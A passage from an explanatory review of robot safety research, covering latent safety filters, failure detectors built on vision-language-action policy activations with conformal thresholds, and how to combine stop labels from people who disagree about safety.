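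A world model can also be wrong about situations absent from its recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in training. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place, so a filter using this model would classify the route as safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure, so that the filter avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. They used it for Jenga, where a tower of wooden blocks can fall in far more ways than anyone could record.

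But the predictors can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, let a simulated car drive onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Their own filter checks each prediction against the latent state that the encoder computes from the next observation:

error = ‖observed z − predicted z‖

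Large recent prediction errors widen a circle of plausible latent states around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find inside the circle. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, and the safety policy steered the car away in time.

They also compared the filter with three others in 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other three prevented only half as many failures as theirs. But the method reacts only after a prediction has been wrong, which may be too late if the first error causes the failure. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error leaves the circle, not how often the robot fails.

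### How much safe behaviour the filter blocks

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the downside of this caution in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. They calibrated three filters to each accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The filters differed only in how they turned images into latent states.

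| Source of the latent state | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but almost half of runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached, while the other two stopped the ball too often.

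The problem was the world model's latent state, which hardly registered the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter based on the ordinary world model gave both scenes the same answer in every pair, so it could refuse the action in the unsafe scene only by also refusing it in the safe one. It accepted only about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The separate encoder reduced the 15% to 3%. These figures come from one simple maze with labels from the simulator, so they may be quite different for a robot arm.

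### Failure images compared with stop labels

Two people are more likely to agree that there are sweets on the table than on when a lift began to look risky. Both kinds of label mark one moment, so they take similar effort per run.

The failure-image method needs many more runs, however. The bag of sweets took 1,300 runs on a real robot, whereas the researcher who labelled the flights around the ladder watched 100 simulated ones. The method also needs failures to happen. The sweets task used 150 runs with deliberate spills, the tomato task used 150 failed runs out of 500, and a simulated task in which an arm had to avoid toppling a vase used 1,286 out of 3,000. Spilling sweets does little harm, but nobody would collect 150 examples of torn tissue from patients. A person with a stop button can end a run before the damage occurs.

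The original latent safety filter has no limit on missed warnings like the one in Theorem VI.1. Later researchers added conformal limits, but they had to set aside 50 failures for calibration in the rice experiment and 598 in the maze. The maze limit applies to each proposed action separately, and only if unsafe proposals resemble those in the recordings. If a planner proposed ten unsafe actions in a run, a 2% limit on each would allow up to a 20% chance that the filter accepted at least one. The limit in Theorem VI.1 covers the whole run, but it applies only to warnings, whereas a latent safety filter also computes what the robot should do next.

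The two methods also suit different hazards. A drone that flies through a ladder without touching it causes no damage that a camera could record. A labeller could still mark every image of the drone between the ladder's legs as a failure, and the recursion would then find the states from which the drone can no longer avoid flying through it. Labelling images this way wouldn't work for someone who objects to how fast the drone passes them, because a single image doesn't show its speed.

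## Do failure labels work for general-purpose robot policies?

The drone in the gate experiment performed one task, and each latent safety filter protected one task. A vision-language-action policy has to handle many tasks, including some that were not part of its training. Its developers take a neural network already trained on pictures and text from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting policy can turn a camera image and an instruction, such as "unfold the cloth", into movements. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, a separate network produces the movements, often by refining a rough guess. In the other, the main network outputs them as a series of symbols, much as a chatbot outputs words.

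Nobody can list every input on which a general-purpose policy fails, because users can phrase an instruction in countless ways, and the objects, lighting and camera position can all vary at once. Knowing what has changed is not enough to predict whether the policy will fail. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a policy called OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of change. OpenVLA failed in 27.5% of runs when the layout of the objects changed and in 77.5% when the camera's viewpoint changed. But in each of the 70 combinations of task and change, it succeeded in some of the 20 runs and failed in others.

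The alternative is to look for signs of failure during the run. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) note that general-purpose policies succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones. A detector therefore has to work on tasks with no labelled runs. It also can't treat everything unfamiliar as a failure, the way Seo and colleagues did for Jenga, because these policies often succeed in unfamiliar situations.

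### Detecting failure from the policy's activations

Their detector, also called SAFE, uses the policy's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons output while it computes a movement. Gu and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Run the policy many times on several tasks and record the activations of its last layer.
2. Label each run as a success or a failure, depending on whether the robot completed the task.
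3. Train a small neural network to turn the activations into a failure score.
4. Set a threshold for each moment of the run, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds it.

In the version that did best on new tasks, the small network gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the total so far. Training pushes this total up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. A fixed threshold would suit such a score badly, because the total can only grow and a long successful run might eventually cross it. The threshold therefore varies over time:

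threshold at step t = (average score of successful runs at step t) + (margin at step t)

Conformal prediction sets the margin so that a chosen share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. Training the detector takes less than a minute, and each check takes less than a millisecond.

The researchers tested SAFE with several policies in simulation and with one on a real robot arm, which attempted 13 tasks such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate. For each real task they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs, 780 in all. They left three of the 13 tasks out of training so they could test SAFE on new tasks. The table reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

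| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, SAFE | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Simulation, nearest neighbours | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Real arm, SAFE | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Real arm, nearest neighbours | 80.4% | 60.3% |

The nearest-neighbour method closely resembles the drone method, but it measures distances between activations and uses every step of a failed run instead of only the last. In simulation, it matched SAFE on familiar tasks and did worse on new ones.

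On the real arm, SAFE's performance on new tasks is closer to chance than to its performance on familiar ones. Gu and colleagues suspect the real tasks varied so much that their failures had little in common. A user who wants reliable alarms for a new task on a real robot would probably still have to label some runs of it.

### Limits on false alarms and limits on misses

SAFE sets its threshold using successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms. If the user chooses 15%, at most 15% of successful runs should trigger an alarm. Feldman and colleagues set theirs using error states, so their guarantee limits misses. Neither guarantee limits the other kind of error. For example, a detector whose scores were random noise could satisfy SAFE's guarantee at 15% while missing at least 85% of failures.

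SAFE's guarantee also requires future successful runs to resemble those used to set the threshold, but runs on new tasks may not. In three of the five settings Gu and colleagues tested, the detector's false alarms on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms and missed failures together. The user sets a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch before they happen. The software then uses the labelled runs to look for thresholds at which both limits hold with 90% confidence. If it finds none, it reports that it can't meet the request. The 90% confidence applies to the specific system the user has built, whereas the drone's guarantee is an average over many possible data sets.

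The software returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions of the experiment, depending on the limits. Whenever it returned one, both limits held on further runs of familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86% of these cases and the limit on misses in 57 to 90%. These percentages are rough because each comes from ten or fewer cases, but they show that the guarantee can't be relied on for new tasks.

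### Labelling the moment a run went wrong

Like the whole-run verdicts described earlier, SAFE's labels mark the normal beginning of a failed run as failing. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to correct this. They went through 500 simulated runs for each of three policies frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly strayed from its task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too, so a successful run could contain a stretch labelled as failing.

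Labelling every run like this is slow, so their detector learns in two stages, the first of which needs no human labels. One of the policies, π0, plans 50 movements at a time, carries out five and plans again, so successive plans overlap. The software gives each moment a provisional failure score based on how much the overlapping parts differ and how large the movements are. The detector learns to predict this score from the policy's activations.

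In the second stage, the software chooses which runs a person should label. If the detector gives a moment a probability p of failure, its uncertainty is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. The software averages it over each run and requests labels for the runs with the highest averages. The researchers had already annotated all the runs, so they seem to have simulated this by revealing only the requested labels.

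They trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones. The paper gives the label budget as 15% of all 150 runs of the three tasks (about 23 runs) in one place and 15% of the 90 runs used for training (about 14) in another. SAFE had whole-run labels instead. The table gives the ROC-AUC on the new tasks for telling failing moments from normal ones and failed runs from successful ones. Each figure is for the better of two types of network.

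| Policy | What the detector has to identify | SAFE | The few moment labels alone | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Failing moments | 76.6% | 70.7% | 90.5% |
| π0 | Failed runs | 67.7% | 63.9% | 81.8% |
| π0-FAST | Failing moments | 81.9% | 78.6% | 85.8% |
| π0-FAST | Failed runs | 73.4% | 79.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA | Failing moments | 67.7% | 45.0% | 66.5% |
| OpenVLA | Failed runs | 57.2% | 47.9% | 56.1% |

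The gain was large for π0, smaller for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA. Ma, Liu and Zhu point out that OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare.

The choice of which runs to label also mattered. With one type of network, the provisional scores alone identified π0's failing moments in only 31% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stay consistent. Adding labels for randomly chosen runs raised the figure to 78%, and labelling the most uncertain runs instead raised it to 91%.

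Another variant shows more clearly how much the timing itself helps. It started from whole-run labels, as SAFE does, and added moment labels for the most uncertain runs. On new tasks, it identified failed runs better than SAFE for all three policies and both types of network, but it identified failing moments better in only three of these six cases. When the researchers replaced the whole-run labels with provisional scores, the detector improved at identifying failing moments in all six cases, though by only 0.3 points in one. So a few moment labels help, but they don't fully undo what the detector learns from the wrongly labelled beginnings of runs.

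This is encouraging for stop labels, since a person who stops a run marks such a moment anyway. The number of labelled runs is also similar to the 25 to 52 unsafe runs in the Stanford experiments. But the labels alone were not enough, as the table shows, and the detector also needed many unlabelled runs.

### Predicting a failure or recognising one

A whole-run label trains the detector to predict whether the run will eventually fail, while the FailureSpot labels train it to recognize whether the robot is failing now. Applying a failure label to the whole run is therefore not simply a mistake, since the first few seconds can be normal and still contain signs of trouble, such as an awkwardly placed object. With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake.

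Podolinsky and colleagues instead label the period before the failure and leave out everything after it. They argue that a detector trained on the aftermath learns to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each run would score 20%.

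When the new tasks required a skill missing from the training tasks, their detector scored 39% and the better version of SAFE scored 30%. When the tasks were new but the skills were familiar, SAFE scored 42% and their detector 40%. On a real robot with a new task, the two scored 26% and 25%, not much better than random alarms. FailureSpot did worse than SAFE in most of their tests on new tasks, but they group it with methods that score the robot's movements. The original FailureSpot detector uses activations, so it isn't clear that they tested an equivalent version.

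Gemini, a language model, labelled the failure times in this study from the videos, for about one cent per failed run. This removes most of the expense of moment labels, but the detector then learns when a run went wrong from Gemini's labels instead of a person's.

People find that judgement difficult too. Gu and colleagues asked annotators to mark when they would take over from the robot, though they used these labels only to evaluate SAFE. The moment was clear when something broke, but much less clear when the robot froze and might still have recovered, or kept missing an object until time ran out. In those cases, the annotators waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) calls the choice of an exact point fundamentally arbitrary when a robot may retry. A different rule about how long to wait would produce different labels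 from the same videos.

### Changed conditions and real robots

Zhu and colleagues trained a detector specifically for changed conditions. It first estimates the kind of change from the opening image and instruction. It then combines this estimate with the robot's movements and the policy's activations so far. After 60 of at most 220 movements, it reached a ROC-AUC of 85% on tasks it had not trained on. SAFE reached 81% when they retrained it on the same runs.

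The detector's usefulness depends on whether the robot stops at the first alarm. If an operator looks only at the score after the 60th movement, the detector catches 71% of failures and wrongly flags 13% of successful runs. But the score can cross the threshold earlier and then fall back. By the 60th movement, it had crossed at least once in 84% of the failed runs and 51% of the successful ones, so a robot that stopped at the first alarm would have abandoned about half of the runs that were going to succeed.

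Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, instead change the data that SAFE learns from. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and use these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. They report a score called F1, which is high only if most alarms are right and the detector catches most failures. On a real arm, these were the averages over nine threshold settings:

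| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The additional runs helped with both policies, but for π0 neither detector did as well as predicting failure every time. The scores in the first column are high because the robot failed often, in about 58% of the π0 test runs as calculated from the scores. Always predicting failure is useless in practice, so the detectors could still be useful despite scoring lower, but they missed many failures at typical settings. π0 had learned this setup from only 20 demonstrations, and a better policy might fail in more recognisable ways.

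### A failed task is not always unsafe

All these labels are about the task. Gu and colleagues label a run as failed if the robot doesn't do what the instruction asked, and Ma, Liu and Zhu label a moment as failing if the robot no longer makes meaningful progress. Failure sometimes coincides with danger, as when the robot breaks something. But a robot told to put a knife on a plate can swing the blade past someone's hand and still succeed by setting the knife down neatly. It would fail if it stopped above the table until time ran out, though nobody would have needed to press a stop button.

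Training on such labels can make a detector worse at noticing danger. The run with the swinging knife counts as a success, so training lowers the failure score at every step, including the one where the blade passes the hand. The alarm threshold also comes from successful runs, so even if the detector gave the swing a high score, runs like this would raise the threshold until most of them no longer triggered an alarm.

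The FailureSpot labels come a little closer to a judgement of safety, because they can mark part of a successful run as bad. But they mark departures from the task, so they would miss the robot with the knife, which never departs from it. None of these papers appears to count how many successful runs a bystander would have stopped, so it is unclear how often failure labels differ from a bystander's judgement. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the predictions of their detector are not enough on their own to keep people near a robot safe.

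The activations might still be useful for learning what people consider unsafe. An engineer could show labellers recorded runs, including successful ones, and save the policy's activations at the moment of each stop. The drone method's guarantee would also hold for distances between activations if the policy did not train on the labelled runs, but only for the same policy and mix of tasks and conditions. The weak results for new tasks on real robots suggest that labellers would also have to watch runs of each new kind of task.

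## Whose notion of safety is learned when people disagree?

In each Stanford experiment that used human labels, a single author gave all of them, so the drone never had to satisfy two people at once, as a robot in a hospital corridor or a shared workshop must. People can disagree about the same run because they tolerate different amounts of risk or expect the robot to do different things next, or because one of them looked away or pressed the button late.

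Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at two metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. Ada knows this and wants another 1.5 metres to spare. Ben would let the drone stop just short of the wall, but he thinks it brakes at only 1 metre per second squared. Cara knows the brakes and wants 2.5 metres to spare, but she presses the button half a second late. All three stop the drone two metres from the wall, and only other speeds reveal the difference:

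| Speed of the drone | Ada stops it at | Ben stops it at | Cara stops it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.5 m | 2.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.6 m | 4.5 m | 2.1 m |

Ada's stop reflects a preference, which the software should follow. Ben is mistaken about the brakes and would probably correct himself after watching the drone stop a few times. Cara's label marks the danger as starting closer to the wall than she wants, so copying it would ignore her preference.

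Ben's mistake still matters if he has to stand by the wall, because a drone that brakes late will frighten him however good its brakes are. A designer who cares about comfort might follow Ben's forecast until he has seen more flights.

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* tries to separate the three causes. In its model, a supervisor steps in when

V(s) + w ≤ μ

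where V(s) is the safety value of the state according to the supervisor's own idea of how the robot moves, μ is the margin they want, and w is a random error from misjudging the scene or reacting late. The software tries out different beliefs about how fast the car can turn. It picks the one that best explains the stops as falling at a single value of V, with some scatter. The average value is then the margin, and the scatter is the error.

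Even so, the method can't always distinguish a belief from a preference. Five participants stepped in as if they wanted wide, early turns, and the paper describes this as a preference. But the software could only fit beliefs about how fast the car turns, so it would represent a preference for wide turns as a belief that the car turns slowly. The researchers could have asked these participants whether they preferred wide turns or thought the car turned slowly.

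### How much people differ near real robots

In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) studied 61 people, mostly students, in a simulated medical evacuation. A wheeled robot drove an 11-metre route to fetch a casualty. Thirty participants were bystanders, and 31 played casualties whom the robot carried away. Each participant experienced six trips, two at each of three speeds between 0.3 and 0.75 metres per second, and rated how safe they felt.

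The researchers then fitted a personal adjustment factor ρ to each participant's ratings. When a person and the robot approach each other, the predicted feeling of safety is

( (d − b − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46) )^ρ

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here d is the distance in metres and b is the robot's braking distance. The model treats anything within 0.46 metres as unsafe and anything beyond 3.7 metres as safe. If the fraction in brackets is 0.5, a person with ρ = 0.97 should feel 0.51 safe, and one with ρ = 0.29 should feel 0.82 safe. A higher ρ therefore means more caution.

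Those two values are the averages for bystanders and casualties, so the bystanders seem more cautious. But they also felt safer, rating the robot's approach at 4.29 out of 5 on average, against 3.85 for the casualties. Both can be true because ρ relates the rating to the distance. The robot had to drive right up to the casualties, who still gave it fairly good ratings, and the model can only fit those ratings with a low ρ. So ρ doesn't measure how safe someone feels, and a designer who let the robot come closer to everyone with a low ρ might be bringing it closer to the people who already felt less safe.

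The casualties' second trips show the same problem. Their predicted safety fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure made them feel less safe. But the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11. Each person had one fixed ρ, so the prediction could change only with the robot's distance and speed.

People in the same role also differed a lot. The standard error of the bystanders' average ρ was 0.17, which for 30 people implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, more than the 0.68 gap between the two groups. Some of the variation may come from forecasts, since participants who found the robot more predictable also tended to have higher predicted safety.

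In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. Half met it five times at 1.4 metres per second, and the other half met it five times at 2.8. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed (standard deviation 0.94) and 3.56 at the higher speed (standard deviation 1.12). Both standard deviations were about twice the difference between the averages. The researchers had chosen high speeds because they expected people to agree more at high speeds, but the ratings varied more at the higher speed. Some of the variation arose because a hidden operator steered the robot and did not pass everyone at the same distance.

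Both studies suggest that one labeller poorly represents everyone who will meet the robot, though neither asked anyone to stop it, and a person can feel uneasy without wanting to press the button. The place where people label may matter too. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), ten participants met large factory vehicles and on average felt slightly less safe in virtual reality, where the vehicles seemed closer and faster. The sample is too small to be more than a hint, but labels from a simulator could be stricter than labels from the factory floor.

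### Two labellers, two regions

Feldman and colleagues propose a test for whether two labellers agree. The software builds a suspected unsafe region from each person's error states and checks what share of the other person's error states fall inside that region. If both shares are near 1 − ε, the software can pool the data. Otherwise, it keeps both regions and warns when the robot enters either.

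In the hall with two pillars, the first labeller's nine stops gave a region with r = 0.4 for ε = 0.2. Suppose a second labeller watches other flights and also objects when the drone passes a desk where someone works, about seven metres from the line. This person's stops are at

1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 4.1, 4.6, 7.0, 7.2, 7.5, 7.9

The second radius is 0.5, the eighth smallest distance to a neighbour. The second region contains all nine of the first labeller's error states, but the first region contains only five of the second labeller's nine, or 56% instead of about 80%. Only the first region fails the test, because the second labeller shares the first labeller's objections and has one more.

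| Warning region | Positions covered, in metres | Total width |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller | 0.6 to 2.4, 3.5 to 5.4 | 3.7 m |
| Second labeller | 0.6 to 2.3, 3.6 to 5.1, 6.5 to 8.4 | 5.1 m |
| Pooled data | 0.7 to 2.3, 3.6 to 5.3, 6.7 to 8.2 | 4.8 m |
| Both regions kept | 0.6 to 2.4, 3.5 to 5.4, 6.5 to 8.4 | 5.6 m |

With only nine stops, the test can mislead. Even if the first region covered 80% of the second labeller's error states, five or fewer of the nine would fall inside it about 9% of the time. With 25 stops, a share this low would occur less than 1% of the time. It also helps to look at where the misses are, and here all four are by the desk.

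Pooling people's stops gives a smaller region but a weaker guarantee. As with rare kinds of failure, the 20% limit on missed stops applies only to the total. If the two people contribute equally, the system could miss up to 40% of one person's stops, and it could miss every stop from someone who contributes only a tenth of the total.

Pooling also requires the labellers to watch different flights, because two stops of the same flight would lie close together and make the threshold too small.

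Keeping both regions protects each person separately. A new error state of the second labeller lies in that labeller's own region with a probability of at least 80%, and adding the first region cannot lower that probability. If the software also uses safe states, it should build each region using only safe states from that person's own approved flights. Otherwise, flights past the desk that the first labeller approved would shrink the second labeller's region there.

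The drawback is that adding a labeller can enlarge the combined region but never shrink it. Suppose each person's region raises a false alarm in 20% of the flights that everyone would accept. If these alarms were independent, five labellers would produce at least one in 67% of those flights, and ten would in 89%. People's objections overlap, so the real increase would be smaller, but one labeller who stops nearly everything can still make the robot useless for everyone else. The labelling effort also grows, because a limit of 5% requires at least 19 stops from each person, or 190 from ten people.

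A robot that knows who is nearby could use only those people's regions, but it would still have to combine them when several people are present. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) face a similar choice in *FRESHR-GSI*, where they score a robot's safety for a group. They argue against averaging because a robot can be safe for most people and dangerous for a few. In their example, three people have safety values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 0.67, but their formula stays close to the lowest value and gives 0.41.

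### What a crowd has in common

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, look for what people share instead of adding up their objections. Their data record which run each person preferred in pairs of short runs. They assume that people want different things from the robot but all give unsafe actions the same large penalty. If a run lasts 100 steps and each person's own goals add or subtract at most one point per step, two runs can differ by at most 200 points on those goals, so a penalty above 200 outweighs them. Everyone then prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited data from all of them also scores every safe run higher.

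The single model has a weakness where people disagree. It ranks runs by how often they win comparisons, so a group that supplies enough of the data determines the ranking. Consider a drone that can pass a person quickly, pass slowly or take a detour. Most people rank these options in that order. A cautious minority, a share q of the crowd, puts the slow pass first, the detour second and the fast pass last. The average number of comparisons each option wins is:

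- fast pass: 2(1 − q)
- slow pass: 1 + q
- detour: q

When the cautious group makes up 20% of people (q = 20%), the fast pass beats the slow pass by 1.6 to 1.2. The slow pass wins only if the cautious group exceeds a third. Whether the minority is mildly annoyed or terrified doesn't affect the result, because the model counts how often people prefer an option, not how strongly they prefer it.

To avoid following the majority's goals, Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of averaging rewards:

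1. A neural network reads a batch of one person's comparisons and summarises that person's aims in a short code.
2. The software trains a policy for each code, so that each policy pursues different aims but avoids what everyone avoids.
3. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses which of these policies to follow at each step. It maximises only the new task's reward and pays a penalty for codes unlike those in the data.

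They tested two versions on six simulated tasks. The table shows averages when the groups supplied equal numbers of comparisons and when one group supplied ten times as many as the others. A reward of 1 equals that of a method given the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals that of a policy that ignores safety. The first row averages over ten ways of weighting the crowd's reward against the new task's.

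| Method | Reward, equal groups | Reward, one large group | Cost, equal groups | Cost, one large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Combined policies, version 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Combined policies, version 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The method works well when people disagree about goals and one group is dominant. A program generated all the preferences and gave every simulated person the same safety rule, so the experiment did not test disagreement about safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, as inattentive people might, the robot became less safe.

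The paper's appendix discusses what would happen if people had different limits. The only runs they would all object to are those that exceed the most permissive person's limit, so that limit becomes the consensus. If three people tolerate a drone within a metre of them for zero, two and ten seconds per flight, the shared rule is ten seconds. For a cautious minority, this consensus could be even worse than an average of everyone's limits. Ruling out every run that any labeller objects to would instead give the most cautious person the most influence.

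### Owner, bystander or expert

We can't use a formula to decide whose stops should count. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) describes the conditions under which a robot must be safe, including what counts as failure, as a kind of social contract between its operator, the public and policymakers. People who provide stop labels set some of those conditions, so choosing who labels is partly a political decision.

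The owner knows what the drone is for and bears the loss when it breaks or is interrupted needlessly. These are good reasons to let the owner decide how close it may fly to the owner's own lamp. But an owner who profits from faster deliveries has an incentive to let risky runs finish, and can't accept a risk on behalf of the neighbours.

Bystanders bear the risk of injury without having chosen the robot, so they have the strongest claim to say when it is too close or too fast. They may also misjudge what it will do, and they gain little from its work, so they have less reason to tolerate a false alarm. Volunteers are an imperfect sample of bystanders. Of the 32 people in the corridor study, 20 were already familiar with mobile robots, and Jafari and colleagues expected their answers to be too favourable. It would be better to recruit people who will share the space with the robot and let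 them label from where they will stand.

Experts can predict more accurately and notice hazards that others miss, such as a battery about to fail. They are therefore the best judges of whether a drone can still brake, but they have no special authority over how much clearance a nervous patient should accept. It would be sensible for experts to label approaching collisions and for bystanders to label what they would not tolerate, and to keep the two labelled regions separate. But bystanders should not have an unlimited veto. If people keep stopping a wheelchair user's assistive robot because they dislike sharing a lift with it, the operator shouldn't teach it to stay out of the lift.

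A lenient labeller should not be able to reduce protection for people who haven't agreed to the risk, or can't, such as children. Nor should they be able to loosen a limit set by law, such as the distance between a robot arm and a worker. For example, an owner alone in a workshop may reasonably let a drone scrape the furniture, but not let it fly 20 centimetres above a sleeping baby.

The software has to enforce this separately, because the conformal guarantee covers only what the labeller would stop. An engineer should remove from the safe examples any flights over the cot that the owner let finish, and program the minimum distance as a fixed limit that no label can relax.
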